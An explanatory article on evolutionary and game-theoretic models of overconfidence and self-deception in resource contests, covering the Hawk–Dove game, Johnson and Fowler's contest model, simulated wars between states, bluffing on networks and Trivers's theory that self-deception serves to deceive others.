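# Evolutionary models of overconfidence and self-deception in resource contests

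## What the terms mean and why a false self-image is a puzzle

Evolutionary models of overconfidence use game theory and population biology to try to explain how agents could come to believe they are stronger or more able than they are. Most of these models concern resource contests, in which two animals, people, firms or states want the same thing, such as a territory, a mate or a market. Each has to decide, without knowing for certain who would win, whether to fight for it or leave it to the other.

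A false belief looks like a handicap in such a contest. An agent that overrates its own strength picks fights with rivals who then beat it, and it gets injured or loses time or money. An agent with an accurate view of itself avoids those fights. Over many contests the accurate agent should end up with more food and offspring, or more profit and imitators, and the error should disappear. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), describe the default presumption that true beliefs help an organism and false ones harm it. Economists commonly assume that some process of learning or selection rewards people who see things correctly, and Johnson and Fowler (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* that a large class of economic models depends on this idea. Yet psychologists widely report that people are overconfident, and writers have blamed overconfidence for disasters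 from the First World War to the financial crisis of 2008. If the trait is both common and harmful, either something sustains it or the measurements are wrong.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" refers to three different errors, which researchers have often treated as one. Moore and Healy distinguished them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

Overestimation is believing that one's ability or performance is better than it is, as when a student who got three questions right on a ten-question quiz thinks she got five. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher than one does. The same student would be overplacing herself if she thought her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being more certain of one's beliefs than their accuracy warrants. For example, people asked for the length of the Nile might give a range that they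 are 90 per cent sure contains the true figure, but such ranges contain it less than half the time. Moore and Healy found that roughly 64 per cent of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31 per cent overprecision and only 5 per cent overplacement, though many more studies of overplacement appear under the name "better-than-average" effect.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right or winning. A boxer who gives himself a 70 per cent chance before each of a hundred bouts is well calibrated if he wins about seventy of them, and overconfident if he wins fifty. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A boxer who rates every bout as an even chance and wins half of them is perfectly calibrated, even if he cannot tell which opponents to avoid.

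Evidence for one of these errors is not evidence for the others. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks but rank themselves below others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores and rank themselves above others. In a contest between two parties, however, overestimation and overplacement can lead to the same decisions, because the outcome depends on the difference between the two strengths. An agent that adds a fixed amount to its estimate of its own strength makes the same decisions as one that subtracts that amount from its estimate of its rival's.

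Self-deception is narrower than any of these. It means holding a favourable false belief because one is motivated to, despite having access to contrary evidence. A young animal that has never lost a fight may overrate itself simply because it lacks such evidence, which would not be self-deception.

### Belief, threshold and value

An agent that starts a fight has not thereby shown what it believes. Suppose that the winner of a fight gains a prize worth V, the loser pays a cost C, and the agent puts its chance of winning at p. Fighting brings an expected gain of pV − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

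p > C / (V + C).

The right-hand side is the best decision threshold. The agent should compete if its estimated chance of winning is above this threshold. If the value of the prize equals the harm from a defeat, the threshold is one half.

An agent whose true chance of beating a certain rival is 40 per cent, with V equal to C, walks away if it knows its chance and wants to maximise its gains. It might still fight because it believes that its chance is 60 per cent. It might also know that its chance is 40 per cent but follow a fixed rule of fighting whenever its chance is above 35 per cent. Or it might value the prize at twice its real worth, which lowers its threshold to one third. In all three cases the agent fights and loses, on average, a fifth of C per fight. Only the agent with the inflated estimate is overconfident, but an onlooker could not identify it from this fight, and natural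 selection would not favour or penalise it relative to the others.

A low threshold is not necessarily a mistake either. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), Efferson, McKay and Fehr describe a gamble that pays 10,000 dollars with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise costs one dollar. People who take it will usually lose a dollar, but they should still take it because it is worth about 99 dollars on average. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of smoke alarms, which manufacturers set to go off at burnt toast because missing a real fire would be far worse. According to the logic of error management, when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, a good rule leads to the less harmful mistake more often.

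McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, worked out how far the threshold can fall in a choice between two actions. If the worse error is z times as harmful as the milder one, an agent that reliably picks the better option needs only a belief of 1/(1 + z) before it acts to avoid the worse error. That threshold is one half when the errors are equally harmful, a quarter when the ratio is three, and a tenth when it is nine. Most of the drop comes at low ratios, so modest differences in harm can produce very lopsided behaviour. In a contest, an agent loses V by passing up a fight it would have won and C by entering a fight it loses, so z is V/C and the agent should fight once its belief that it would win reaches 1/(1 + V/C).

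McKay and Efferson therefore warned about inferring beliefs from behaviour. In a fuller version of their model, an agent becomes more likely to act if it thinks the favourable state of the world is more probable, thinks the difference in costs is larger, or becomes more certain that there is a difference in costs. Infinitely many combinations of these beliefs produce the same behaviour, including some in which one belief has shifted towards caution. Young men, for example, seem to make riskier choices than other people, but *Overconfidence over the lifespan* raises the possibility that they simply tolerate risk better.

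Even in experiments, it is hard to tell whether a biased choice reflects a false belief. Wilke and Barrett had people search for resources in a computer task and guess, after each hit or miss, what would come next. Every correct guess earned the same amount, so unequal payoffs could not explain a bias toward one guess. The players guessed as though hits came in streaks, although the sequence was equivalent to a series of coin tosses, which suggests a false belief. McKay and Efferson objected that every way of guessing earns the same when the sequence is random, so a player who knew it was random could also guess in streaks and lose nothing. They propose designing tasks in which a false belief and a true one lead to different choices.

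### Selection by payoff

In these models, selection is any process that makes strategies more common when they earn more. It may be genetic, as when successful animals leave more offspring that inherit their behaviour. It may also be learning, as when a trader drops a method that loses money, or imitation, as when firms copy the most profitable firm in the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a rule for both biological and cultural change. A strategy's share of the population in the next round equals its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. If 20 per cent of the population plays boldly and earns 12 when the average is 10, the bold share rises to 24 per cent.

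The payoff in this rule is the material payoff, meaning what an agent actually gains. An agent that expects to win six fights in ten but wins only four leaves the number of offspring, or attracts the number of imitators, that four wins bring. A flattering belief can therefore spread only by changing the behavior of the believer or of those who deal with the believer, however pleasant it is to hold.

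What a strategy earns also depends on what everyone else is doing. Boldness pays well among the timid and badly among the bold. Biologists therefore ask whether a strategy can hold its ground once it is common. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define an evolutionarily stable strategy as one such that, if every member of a population adopts it, no mutant strategy can do better. To state this exactly, write E(A, B) for the payoff to an agent playing A against an opponent playing B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, one of two conditions holds:

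- E(S, S) > E(M, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

While mutants are rare, nearly everyone meets residents, so a mutant that does worse against residents than they do against each other dies out. If it does equally well, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with mutants. To resist invasion, residents must then do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

### The Hawk–Dove game

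The standard application of these ideas began with the question of why animals of the same species usually fight without seriously harming each other, even when they have horns or teeth that could kill. Many biologists had explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that such "limited war" also benefits the individual animal.

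In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is hurt or its opponent gives way. A Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of taking the prize or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize without injury, and two Doves share the prize equally. The table gives the average payoff to the animal named on the left.

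| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Let h be the share of Hawks in the population, and suppose that animals meet at random. Then the average payoffs are

Hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

Dove: (1 − h)V/2

and subtracting the second from the first leaves

Hawk − Dove = (V − hC)/2.

If V exceeds C, this difference is positive for any h. Hawks always earn more than Doves, so their share grows every generation until they take over the population. A lone Dove among Hawks gets nothing, while the Hawks still gain a little on average from fighting each other.

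If C exceeds V, the sign of the difference depends on how many Hawks there are. When h is below V/C Hawks earn more and become more common, and when h is above V/C they fight each other too often and Doves gain on them. The population settles where the two do equally well, at

h = V/C.

For example, if the prize adds 4 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, 40 per cent of the animals are Hawks. A Hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Sixteen per cent of meetings end in a real fight. Each animal would average 2 if all were Doves, so selection has left every animal worse off, yet none can do better by switching strategy.

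The same balance can arise if every animal plays Hawk with probability V/C and Dove the rest of the time, and this mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable. Hawk and Dove earn the same against the residents, so any mutant does as well against them as they do against each other, and stability depends on the second condition. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability m, a resident earns C(V/C − m)²/2 more than another such mutant would. This is positive unless m equals V/C, in which case the mutant is no different from the residents.

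Hawks in the Hawk-Dove game are bold but not overconfident. They hold no beliefs about their own strength, and any two Hawks have the same chance of winning, so they have nothing to misjudge. The game shows that aggression can survive in a population even though it seriously harms the aggressors, and that how common it remains depends on the value of the prize relative to the harm from injury. To test whether a false self-image is beneficial, a model also needs animals that differ in strength and that judge, with some error, how they compare with their rivals.

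Theorists have proposed four ways an inflated self-image might benefit its holder. It may lead the holder to claim resources that a stronger but more cautious rival would leave alone, as in Johnson and Fowler's model. It may help the holder deceive others, as the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued. It may also change rivals' behavior because they expect a fight, or keep the holder working at a task that someone with an accurate self-image would abandon. The main rival view is that an agent with accurate beliefs and a well-chosen threshold for acting does at least as well. McKay and Efferson hold that false beliefs can be adaptive only if some constraint, such as the demands of the neural machinery, prevents accurate ones. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) argue in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that the explanations from conflict and from self-deception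 are still incomplete in crucial respects.

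## The Johnson–Fowler model of contests over resources

Johnson and Fowler's model adds differences in strength, and errors in judging them, to a contest like the Hawk–Dove game. An agent's confidence affects only its own decision whether to claim a prize. Confidence does not make the agent fight better or try harder, and rivals cannot see it, so any benefit has to come from the claims the agent makes.

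### The rules of a contest

Two agents, i and j, come across a prize worth r. They have strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, and i's advantage is the difference a = θᵢ − θⱼ. Strengths average zero across the population and are scaled so that a has a standard deviation of 1.

Each agent either claims the prize or leaves it. If only one claims it, that agent gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one always takes the prize. If neither claims it, the prize goes to waste. Johnson and Fowler note that letting luck affect who wins would not change the model's results.

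With perfect information nobody would fight, since the weaker agent would know it was going to lose and would stay away. The model therefore includes a perception error. Agent i sees its rival's strength as θⱼ + νᵢ, where νᵢ is +ε or −ε with equal probability, and the two agents' errors are independent. Agent i sees its own strength as θᵢ + kᵢ, where kᵢ is its self-assessment bias, which is positive for an overconfident agent, zero for an unbiased one and negative for an underconfident one.

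An agent claims the prize if it thinks it would win a fight, which means that

θᵢ + kᵢ > θⱼ + νᵢ, or equivalently a > νᵢ − kᵢ.

Its expected payoff is

P(wins a fight) × (r − c) − P(loses a fight) × c + P(claims unopposed) × r.

The claiming rule does not include r or c, so an agent cannot decide to be bolder when the prize is large. Selection can adjust boldness to the usual stakes over generations, because agents whose bias suits those stakes earn more.

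The next table shows how the bias and the perception error combine. Each cell gives the advantage an agent needs before it claims.

| Agent | Overestimates its rival | Underestimates its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (k = ε) | a > 0 | a > −2ε |
| Unbiased (k = 0) | a > ε | a > −ε |
| Underconfident (k = −ε) | a > 2ε | a > 0 |

When an overconfident agent overestimates its rival, the two mistakes cancel and it claims the prize exactly when it is stronger. When it underestimates its rival, the mistakes add up, and it also challenges rivals up to 2ε stronger than itself. In either case, it never gives up a prize it could win. An underconfident agent never challenges a stronger rival, but it often gives up prizes it would have won.

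### When overconfidence pays

The model's main results follow from comparing these two types. Let q be the probability that an agent is stronger than its rival by less than 2ε, which by symmetry is also the probability that it is weaker by less than 2ε. An agent that switches from underconfidence to overconfidence makes new claims when it is slightly stronger but overestimates its rival, and when it is slightly weaker but underestimates its rival. Each of these situations has probability q/2.

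Suppose first that everyone else is overconfident. If the agent is slightly stronger, its new claim wins r, and it has to fight for the prize half the time, at an average cost of c/2. If it is slightly weaker, its rival is certain to claim as well, so the new claim costs c and brings nothing. The net gain from switching is

(q/2)(r − c/2 − c) = (q/2)(r − 3c/2),

which is positive when r/c exceeds 3/2.

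Now suppose that everyone else is underconfident. A slightly weaker rival never claims, so the agent gets r for free when it is slightly stronger. When it is slightly weaker, its rival claims only half the time, so the agent gets r or loses c with equal probability. The net gain is

(q/2)(r + r/2 − c/2) = (q/4)(3r − c),

which is positive when r/c exceeds 1/3.

Above 3/2, then, overconfidence beats underconfidence whatever the others do, and below 1/3 it always loses. In between, each type does better when it is rare, and the two settle into a mix in which the overconfident share is

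p = (3r − c)/(r + 2c).

Two thirds of the agents are overconfident if the prize is worth as much as the cost of a fight, and one fifth if it is worth half as much.

Johnson and Fowler also checked whether agents with any other bias could invade. In an overconfident population, a bias k greater than ε only leads to more fights against stronger rivals, who always claim the resource, so selection does not raise k above ε. All the stable populations are listed below.

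| Prize-to-cost ratio r/c | Populations that resist invasion |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | All overconfident (k = ε) |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mix of overconfident (k = ε) and underconfident (k = −ε) agents; also an unbiased population, if ε is small enough |
| Below 1/3 | All underconfident (k = −ε); also, for moderate ε, a mix of unbiased and very underconfident (k = −2ε) agents |

If perception errors are tiny, an unbiased population can be stable across almost the whole range from 1/3 to 3/2. With normally distributed strengths and ε = 1, the range shrinks to roughly 0.56 to 0.90, and it disappears when ε exceeds about 1.34. Within the range, the mix of over- and underconfident agents is also stable, so which of the two populations evolves depends on the initial population.

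### A prisoner's dilemma

A numerical example shows how the spread of overconfidence affects payoffs. Suppose r = 2, c = 1 and ε = 1, and the advantage is normally distributed. The prize-to-cost ratio, r/c, is 2, so in theory everyone becomes overconfident.

Consider an overconfident agent among unbiased ones. There are four equally likely combinations of errors:

- If both agents overestimate each other, they never claim at the same time, and the overconfident agent averages 1.00.
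- If it overestimates its rival while the rival underestimates it, it averages 0.66.
- If it underestimates its rival while the rival overestimates it, it averages 1.55, because many stronger rivals leave it the prize.
- If both underestimate each other, they often fight, and it averages only 0.18.

The mean of the four is 0.85. The same calculation for the other pairings gives this table of expected payoffs to the agent named on the left.

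| | Among unbiased agents | Among overconfident agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased agent** | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| **Overconfident agent** | 0.85 | 0.52 |

An agent earns about 0.19 more by being overconfident, whichever type it meets, but about 0.32 less when its rival is overconfident. The contest is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing selfishly but both end up worse off than if neither had. If 1 per cent of a large, otherwise unbiased population is overconfident, selection by payoff raises that share to about 1.28 per cent in the next generation. The share keeps growing until everyone is overconfident, while the average payoff falls from 0.66 to 0.52.

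The drop comes from more frequent fighting. Unbiased agents fight in about 17 per cent of their meetings and leave the prize unclaimed in another 17 per cent. Overconfident agents never leave it unclaimed, but they fight in 48 per cent of meetings. Johnson and Fowler write that overconfidence "maximizes individual fitness", but this is true only in the sense that it is an individual's best reply to what the others do. In this example, every agent would be better off if all were unbiased.

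With ε = 1 and only these two types, overconfidence spreads once r/c exceeds about 0.90. It lowers the population's average payoff when r/c is below about 3.6 and raises it when r/c is higher, because the population would then lose more from unclaimed prizes than from the extra fights.

Overconfidence also loses one of its benefits as it spreads. Johnson and Fowler say it helps agents win prizes that stronger but cautious rivals leave alone, and keeps them from abandoning prizes they would surely win. When everyone has k = ε, the stronger agent always claims, so the weaker agent never gets the prize. Overconfidence persists because an agent that gave it up would sometimes yield to weaker rivals.

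The preprint version of the supplement contains two errors. First, the formula for an unbiased agent among overconfident ones uses the constant ½ instead of ¾, which would give −0.17 in this example instead of 0.33. This error carries over into the condition for overconfident agents to resist unbiased ones, but the corrected condition never requires r/c to be above 3/2, so the main result stands. Second, the supplement gives 2.37 as the ratio above which overconfident agents can invade an unbiased population when ε = 1, but its payoff formulas give about 0.90.

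### Why the bias grows with uncertainty

Real errors of judgement vary in size, so Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the perception error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. They drew 10,000 random combinations of r, c and ε and looked for the stable level of bias in each. Populations became overconfident when r/c was above about 0.7 and underconfident when it was below. There were no stable mixes, and an unbiased population was stable only at the single ratio where the two tendencies balance. This threshold is less than half the 3/2 threshold for the two-valued error, so the assumed shape of the errors strongly affects the exact figure but not the direction of the effect.

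In both versions, larger perception errors lead to a larger bias. With the two-valued error the relation is exact, because the bias has to cancel an overestimate of size ε. More generally, if agents see each other's strength accurately, one that looks weaker really is weaker, and overconfidence can only lead it into fights that it loses. If they see poorly, looking weaker means little, and an agent that always gives way when it looks weaker loses many prizes that it would have won in a fight, as well as some that its equally ill-informed rival would not have claimed. It does better to claim even when it looks considerably weaker, provided that prizes are valuable. When fights are costly, poor perception is instead a reason for caution, since an agent that looks stronger may not be.

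Johnson and Fowler infer that people should be most overconfident, or most fearful, in situations they understand poorly, such as dealings with distant countries, new technologies or untested leaders. This inference goes beyond the model, in which the size of the error stays fixed throughout each simulation and the population evolves one bias to suit it. A person would become more overconfident in an unfamiliar setting only if the bias also adjusted to the setting.

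Two extensions test how much the results depend on the model's details. In the first, three agents compete for the prize, every agent that joins a fight incurs the cost c, and the winner has to beat all the other claimants. Overconfidence again evolves above a ratio of about 0.7, but extreme bias requires larger perception errors. In the second, fighting costs the winner less than the loser. As expected, this lowers the threshold, to about 0.6 if the winner's cost is 80 per cent of the loser's and to about 0.45 if it is 20 per cent.

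Agents in the simulations also fought more when prizes were more valuable relative to costs. Valuable prizes select for more confident agents, who then fight more often. The model has no rule that directly links the stakes to fighting.

### Hawks and Doves as extreme cases

An agent with an infinite positive bias always claims the resource, like a Hawk, and one with an infinite negative bias never does, like a Dove. If these are the only two types, the model reduces to a version of the Hawk–Dove game. Hawks take over if r is greater than 2c, and otherwise the two types coexist.

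Agents with a moderate bias do better than Hawks or Doves because even a biased assessment of a rival is more useful than none. Unlike Doves, they take prizes from weaker rivals, and unlike Hawks, they avoid fights with much stronger ones. In the numerical example, a Hawk entering the overconfident population would average 0.26, half the residents' average.

Johnson and Fowler also report that bold strategies can dominate even when c is greater than r, in contrast to earlier Hawk–Dove models. The two games count costs differently, but adjusting for this makes the contrast larger, if anything. In the standard game only the loser incurs the cost C, so each of two Hawks bears C/2 on average. In Johnson and Fowler's model both fighters incur c, so c is equivalent to C/2. A ratio r/c of 3/2 therefore corresponds to V/C = 3/4 in the standard game, where Hawks and Doves would coexist.

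Another difference counts against the claim. Two Doves share the prize in the standard game, whereas here a prize that nobody claims is lost, which puts cautious agents at a disadvantage. If two agents who both held back shared the prize instead, an underconfident agent in an overconfident population would collect r/2 whenever it and a slightly weaker rival both stayed away. With this change, the earlier comparison gives a threshold of 2 instead of 3/2 for an all-overconfident population, the same threshold at which Hawks take over the standard game. Part of the advantage of overconfidence therefore depends on unclaimed prizes being lost. This is realistic for food that spoils or a market that a third firm will enter, but less so for a territory that two neighbours could divide.

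### Other routes to the same behaviour

*Selection for positive illusions* (van Veelen and Nowak, 2011), a commentary published alongside the model, described it as a short cut. Fully rational agents would work out how likely their opponent is to claim the resource and what a fight would be worth. The model's agents reach a similar decision by combining a crude rule, "fight if you think you're stronger", with a bias that corrects for its crudeness. Van Veelen and Nowak pointed out that a brain could produce the same winning behaviour without any false belief, by being willing to fight opponents who seem slightly stronger. They left it to later research to decide which description fits people, and critics have since argued that k is only a decision threshold.

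The bias could also be about the value of the prize. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* describes a simulation of animals that compete for food and may misjudge its value to them. Selection favoured animals that overestimated the food, either always or when they were hungry, and never favoured underestimating it. The simulation's assumptions did not guarantee this result, because losing a fight carried a penalty and two animals that both declined to fight could each still get food. Animals that overestimate the food fight more than accurate ones without overestimating their own strength.

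Van Veelen and Nowak added that overconfidence can spread even when it leaves the typical overconfident person worse off, if only the top performers reproduce or attract imitators. For example, people who believe they are skilled at roulette play more and lose more overall, but the biggest winners will be people who have played often.

### Overconfident states in a simulated world

Something similar happens in a simulation of war in *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011). Fifty states divide a 30 × 30 grid of provinces. Each state has resources R and a confidence factor α, and believes it has αR. A state with α = 2 and 100 units of resources plans its wars as though it had 200, while its rivals know that it has 100. The initial values of α have a median of 1, so the states start out unbiased as a group.

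At every step, each state collects a unit of resources from each of its provinces and estimates its chance of defeating each neighbour. It attacks the neighbour it thinks it is most likely to defeat, if it estimates that chance at above one half. A state at war with several neighbours must split its resources among them. The states' true resources determine the odds, and the winner of a war takes a province from the loser. Provinces that lose their capital, or get cut off from it, become independent states and keep the same α.

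Overconfident states came to predominate, even though the additional wars they start are all against stronger opponents. Johnson and colleagues ran the model 50 times for each of 162 combinations of grid size and shape, number of states, spread of α, and how strongly resources decide a war. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 in every combination, averaging 1.61 and ranging from 1.05 to 3.09. States with extremely high confidence factors did poorly.

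Johnson and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, and many of them are eliminated, but a few win several times in a row. These grow large, collect more resources and become hard to defeat. Unbiased states fight mostly when a stronger neighbour attacks them, and they lose their provinces gradually. Most runs ended with a single state on the grid, so the outcome depended on how the best performer fared rather than the average overconfident state. This is the "winner takes all" selection of the roulette example. In the two-agent model, by contrast, overconfidence spreads because it raises the overconfident agent's expected payoff.

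Overconfident states also benefit from attacking together. Since every state picks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, several often attack the same weak state at once, without any agreement, and force it to divide its defences. The simulation leaves out defensive alliances, which require agreement. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that such alliances could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence.

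The result also depends on how destructive wars are and on the chance of victory that a state requires before it attacks. In the main simulations, a state can lose only a province by fighting. When wars also destroy resources on both sides, the surviving states are less confident, and if wars destroy enough, the advantage of overconfidence disappears. The required chance of victory is fixed, and confidence evolves to compensate for it. If it is above one half, unbiased states pass up wars that they would probably win, so overconfidence is even more advantageous. If it is below one half, unbiased states attack too readily, and selection favours underconfidence.

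### Confidence and bluffing on networks

In both of these models, agents don't show their self-image to others. Other theories, including Trivers's, start from the effect of confidence on an audience. For instance, Dawson and de Meza (2026) argue in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* that overconfidence is a credible signal of ability because mistakes harm able people less. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) separated what an agent believes from what it displays, and let both evolve.

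Players in their model occupy the nodes of a network and compete with their neighbours. Each player has a fixed ability γ, believes its ability is γ + α, and shows its neighbours an ability of γ + β, so α measures overconfidence and β measures bluffing. A player claims the prize if its believed ability exceeds its rival's displayed ability. If both claim it, the one with the higher true ability wins the fight. Players tend to copy the overconfidence and bluffing of neighbours who earn more. A player that loses a fight may also be penalised by having its α and β reset to the lowest values in the population.

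Without penalties, players who bluff little disappear first. Once everyone bluffs, modest players keep giving way to rivals who only look strong, and overconfidence spreads because it offsets the exaggeration. The population ends up high in both traits. With penalties, it fluctuates between players low in both traits and players who combine strong bluffing with moderate overconfidence. Li and colleagues found that bluffing always settled at a higher level than overconfidence and was harder to suppress. A bluff can scare off a rival immediately, whereas overconfidence helps only by leading a player to claim resources, and some of those claims end in defeat.

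The prize-to-cost ratio, r/c, mattered much less than in Johnson and Fowler's model. Raising it hardly changed overconfidence and slightly reduced bluffing. One likely reason is that overconfidence here compensates for the bluffs of others, which is needed whatever the prize is worth. Another is that α and β cannot be negative, so a population facing very costly fights could become unbiased but not underconfident. The model therefore cannot reproduce the switch to underconfidence at low r/c.

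Strong players also evolved more overconfidence and bluffing than weak ones, because they usually win when challenged. In the two-agent model, by contrast, an agent's bias is unrelated to its strength.

### Optimism about a partner

A more recent model extends the idea from fights to exchanges in which both sides can gain. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, studied the Centipede Game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. A selfish and perfectly rational player who reasons backwards from the last turn will take at once. In experiments, people rarely do.

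Saponara and colleagues modelled competition among several kinds of player. Some follow the rational strategy, and some aim for their own highest payoff without considering what the partner will do. Others try to anticipate the partner but make errors, which may be neutral or biased towards stopping later or earlier. The researchers set the size of the errors by fitting the model to two earlier experiments with people. The rational strategy never became established. With the larger of the two error sizes, players biased towards stopping later took over the entire population when selection was strong. With the smaller one, they made up more than 60 per cent.

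When selection was weaker, the optimists could coexist with the players who did not reason about their partner, in a ratio of about 60 to 40. Longer games, in which the pot can grow larger, favoured optimism over a wider range of error sizes. If errors were too frequent, reasoning about the partner at all was a disadvantage.

This parallels the finding that valuable prizes favour overconfidence, but these players overestimate how long the game will last rather than their own strength. Two optimists who keep passing divide a larger pot, whereas two overconfident rivals fight over a prize of fixed size, and the fight harms them both.

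## Trivers's theory that self-deception serves to deceive others

Trivers proposed that people come to believe falsehoods, including flattering ones about themselves, because this helps them deceive others. Unlike Johnson and Fowler, he started from how a belief affects people who watch and listen to the believer.

Trivers first proposed the idea in a few lines of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He reasoned that if animals often deceive each other, selection will favour those that can spot deceit. That in turn will favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives and so cannot give them away.

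Trivers gave a fuller account in 2000 in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*. He saw little benefit in self-deception for a solitary organism, which has to deal with the world as it is, but argued that in a social species the conscious mind is partly a front for others to observe. He described five situations in which a false front could help: denying a deception while carrying it out, doing small selfish things without noticing, exaggerating one's merits, holding social theories that favour oneself, and inventing innocent motives. As an example of unnoticed selfishness, he described how he habitually pocketed other people's pens and chalk, and once a Jamaican school principal's keys, without being aware of it at the time.

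Exaggerating one's merits is the form of self-deception closest to overconfidence. Trivers cited a survey in which 94 per cent of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession. This is overplacement, but the figure alone does not show that the professors had a motive for the error or evidence against it. He also suggested that two animals sizing each other up before a fight would notice how highly the other seemed to rate itself, and that selective forgetting could inflate an animal's rating of itself.

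Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) presented the most developed version of the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries by other researchers. They added that self-deception spares people the mental effort of lying and can reduce the punishment if others discover the falsehood. They also extended the theory from particular lies to general self-enhancement, which lets people display more confidence than is warranted and gain socially from it.

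### The argument and its conditions

The theory rests on five premises:

1. Deceiving others often pays.
2. People who lie knowingly tend to give themselves away, because they are nervous, try to suppress their nervousness, and have to keep both the truth and their story in mind.
3. Someone who believes the falsehood shows fewer of these signs.
4. People punish an honest mistake less than a lie.
5. The harm that the false belief does to the believer's own decisions is smaller than these benefits.

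A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. Let l be the chance that a listener believes a deliberate lie, and s the chance that the listener believes the same claim from someone who sincerely holds it. Being believed brings a gain G. If the listener rejects the claim, a liar suffers a penalty L and a sincere speaker a penalty E. The sincere speaker also loses D through bad decisions. Self-deception is then better than lying when

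sG − (1 − s)E − D > lG − (1 − l)L.

The left-hand side also has to be above zero, or the speaker would do better to say nothing.

Critics have questioned how large the difference between s and l can be. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people judge correctly whether someone is lying about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They believed about 53 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of true statements. If self-deceivers are as convincing as people telling the truth, they would be believed only eight percentage points more often than liars.

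Suppose G and L are both 10 and E is 4. Lying then brings 0.6 on average, and self-deception brings 4.54 before subtracting the harm from bad decisions. Greater persuasiveness accounts for 1.6 of the 3.94 difference, and lighter punishment accounts for the other 2.34. But listeners can punish honest mistakes more lightly only if they can tell them from lies, and the same studies suggest they do this poorly.

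Supporters of the theory reply that these experiments make lies unusually hard to detect, because the speakers are usually strangers to the judges, they have little to lose, and nobody can question them. In a small community, people know each other's habits and can ask awkward questions, and a liar risks a lasting loss of trust. This is a reasonable objection to the 54 per cent figure, but a listener who checks the facts will still expose a sincere falsehood as easily as a lie. Self-deception protects only against listeners who judge by the speaker's manner, or who care whether the speaker meant to mislead them.

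### How one mind can deceive itself

A deceiver usually knows the truth and the victim does not, so someone who deceives themselves seems to have to believe and disbelieve the same thing, and to fall for a trick they know about. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argued that this puzzle comes from assuming that self-deception works like deceiving someone else. A person can arrive at a false belief through ordinary biases, without intending to and without also believing the truth.

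The bias can enter when people look for evidence. In one experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a saliva test that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. Those who got bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Someone who keeps looking only after bad news ends up with a flattering sample of the evidence, even if every item in it is accurate.

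Bias can also enter when people interpret what they find. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one supporting each side. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better. Later, people may remember their successes more readily than their failures, or find a respectable reason for a selfish act. None of these steps requires them to believe the unflattering conclusion first.

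Trivers's account is closer to the puzzling kind of self-deception, because he held that the mind stores both the true and the false information, with the truth mostly in the unconscious. He noted that a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the brain but about 500 to enter consciousness, which leaves time for the brain to alter it. Von Hippel and Trivers attributed the split to dissociations between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. These dissociations allow a person to hold conflicting information without consciously accepting a contradiction.

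In support, Trivers cited an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim that illustrates both the split and a problem with it. People listened to recorded voices and said which were their own, while the researchers measured their skin's electrical response, which depends on sweating. Some people failed to recognise their own voice and others claimed a stranger's, but the skin response was usually larger for their own voice whatever they said. People started denying their own voice after the researchers made them feel bad about themselves, which suggests a motive for the denial.

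Yet Trivers says sweat is one of the signs by which a listener can catch a liar. The people who denied their own voices also had the largest skin responses to all the voices. If people who deceive themselves still know the truth unconsciously, their bodies may reveal it. Trivers suggested testing whether self-deception makes people harder to catch, with or without a lie detector.

### The cost of believing one's own story

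Trivers acknowledged that self-deception generally makes people see reality, especially social reality, less accurately and leaves their minds fragmented and inefficient. For example, his own unconscious thefts sometimes left him without chalk for his lectures.

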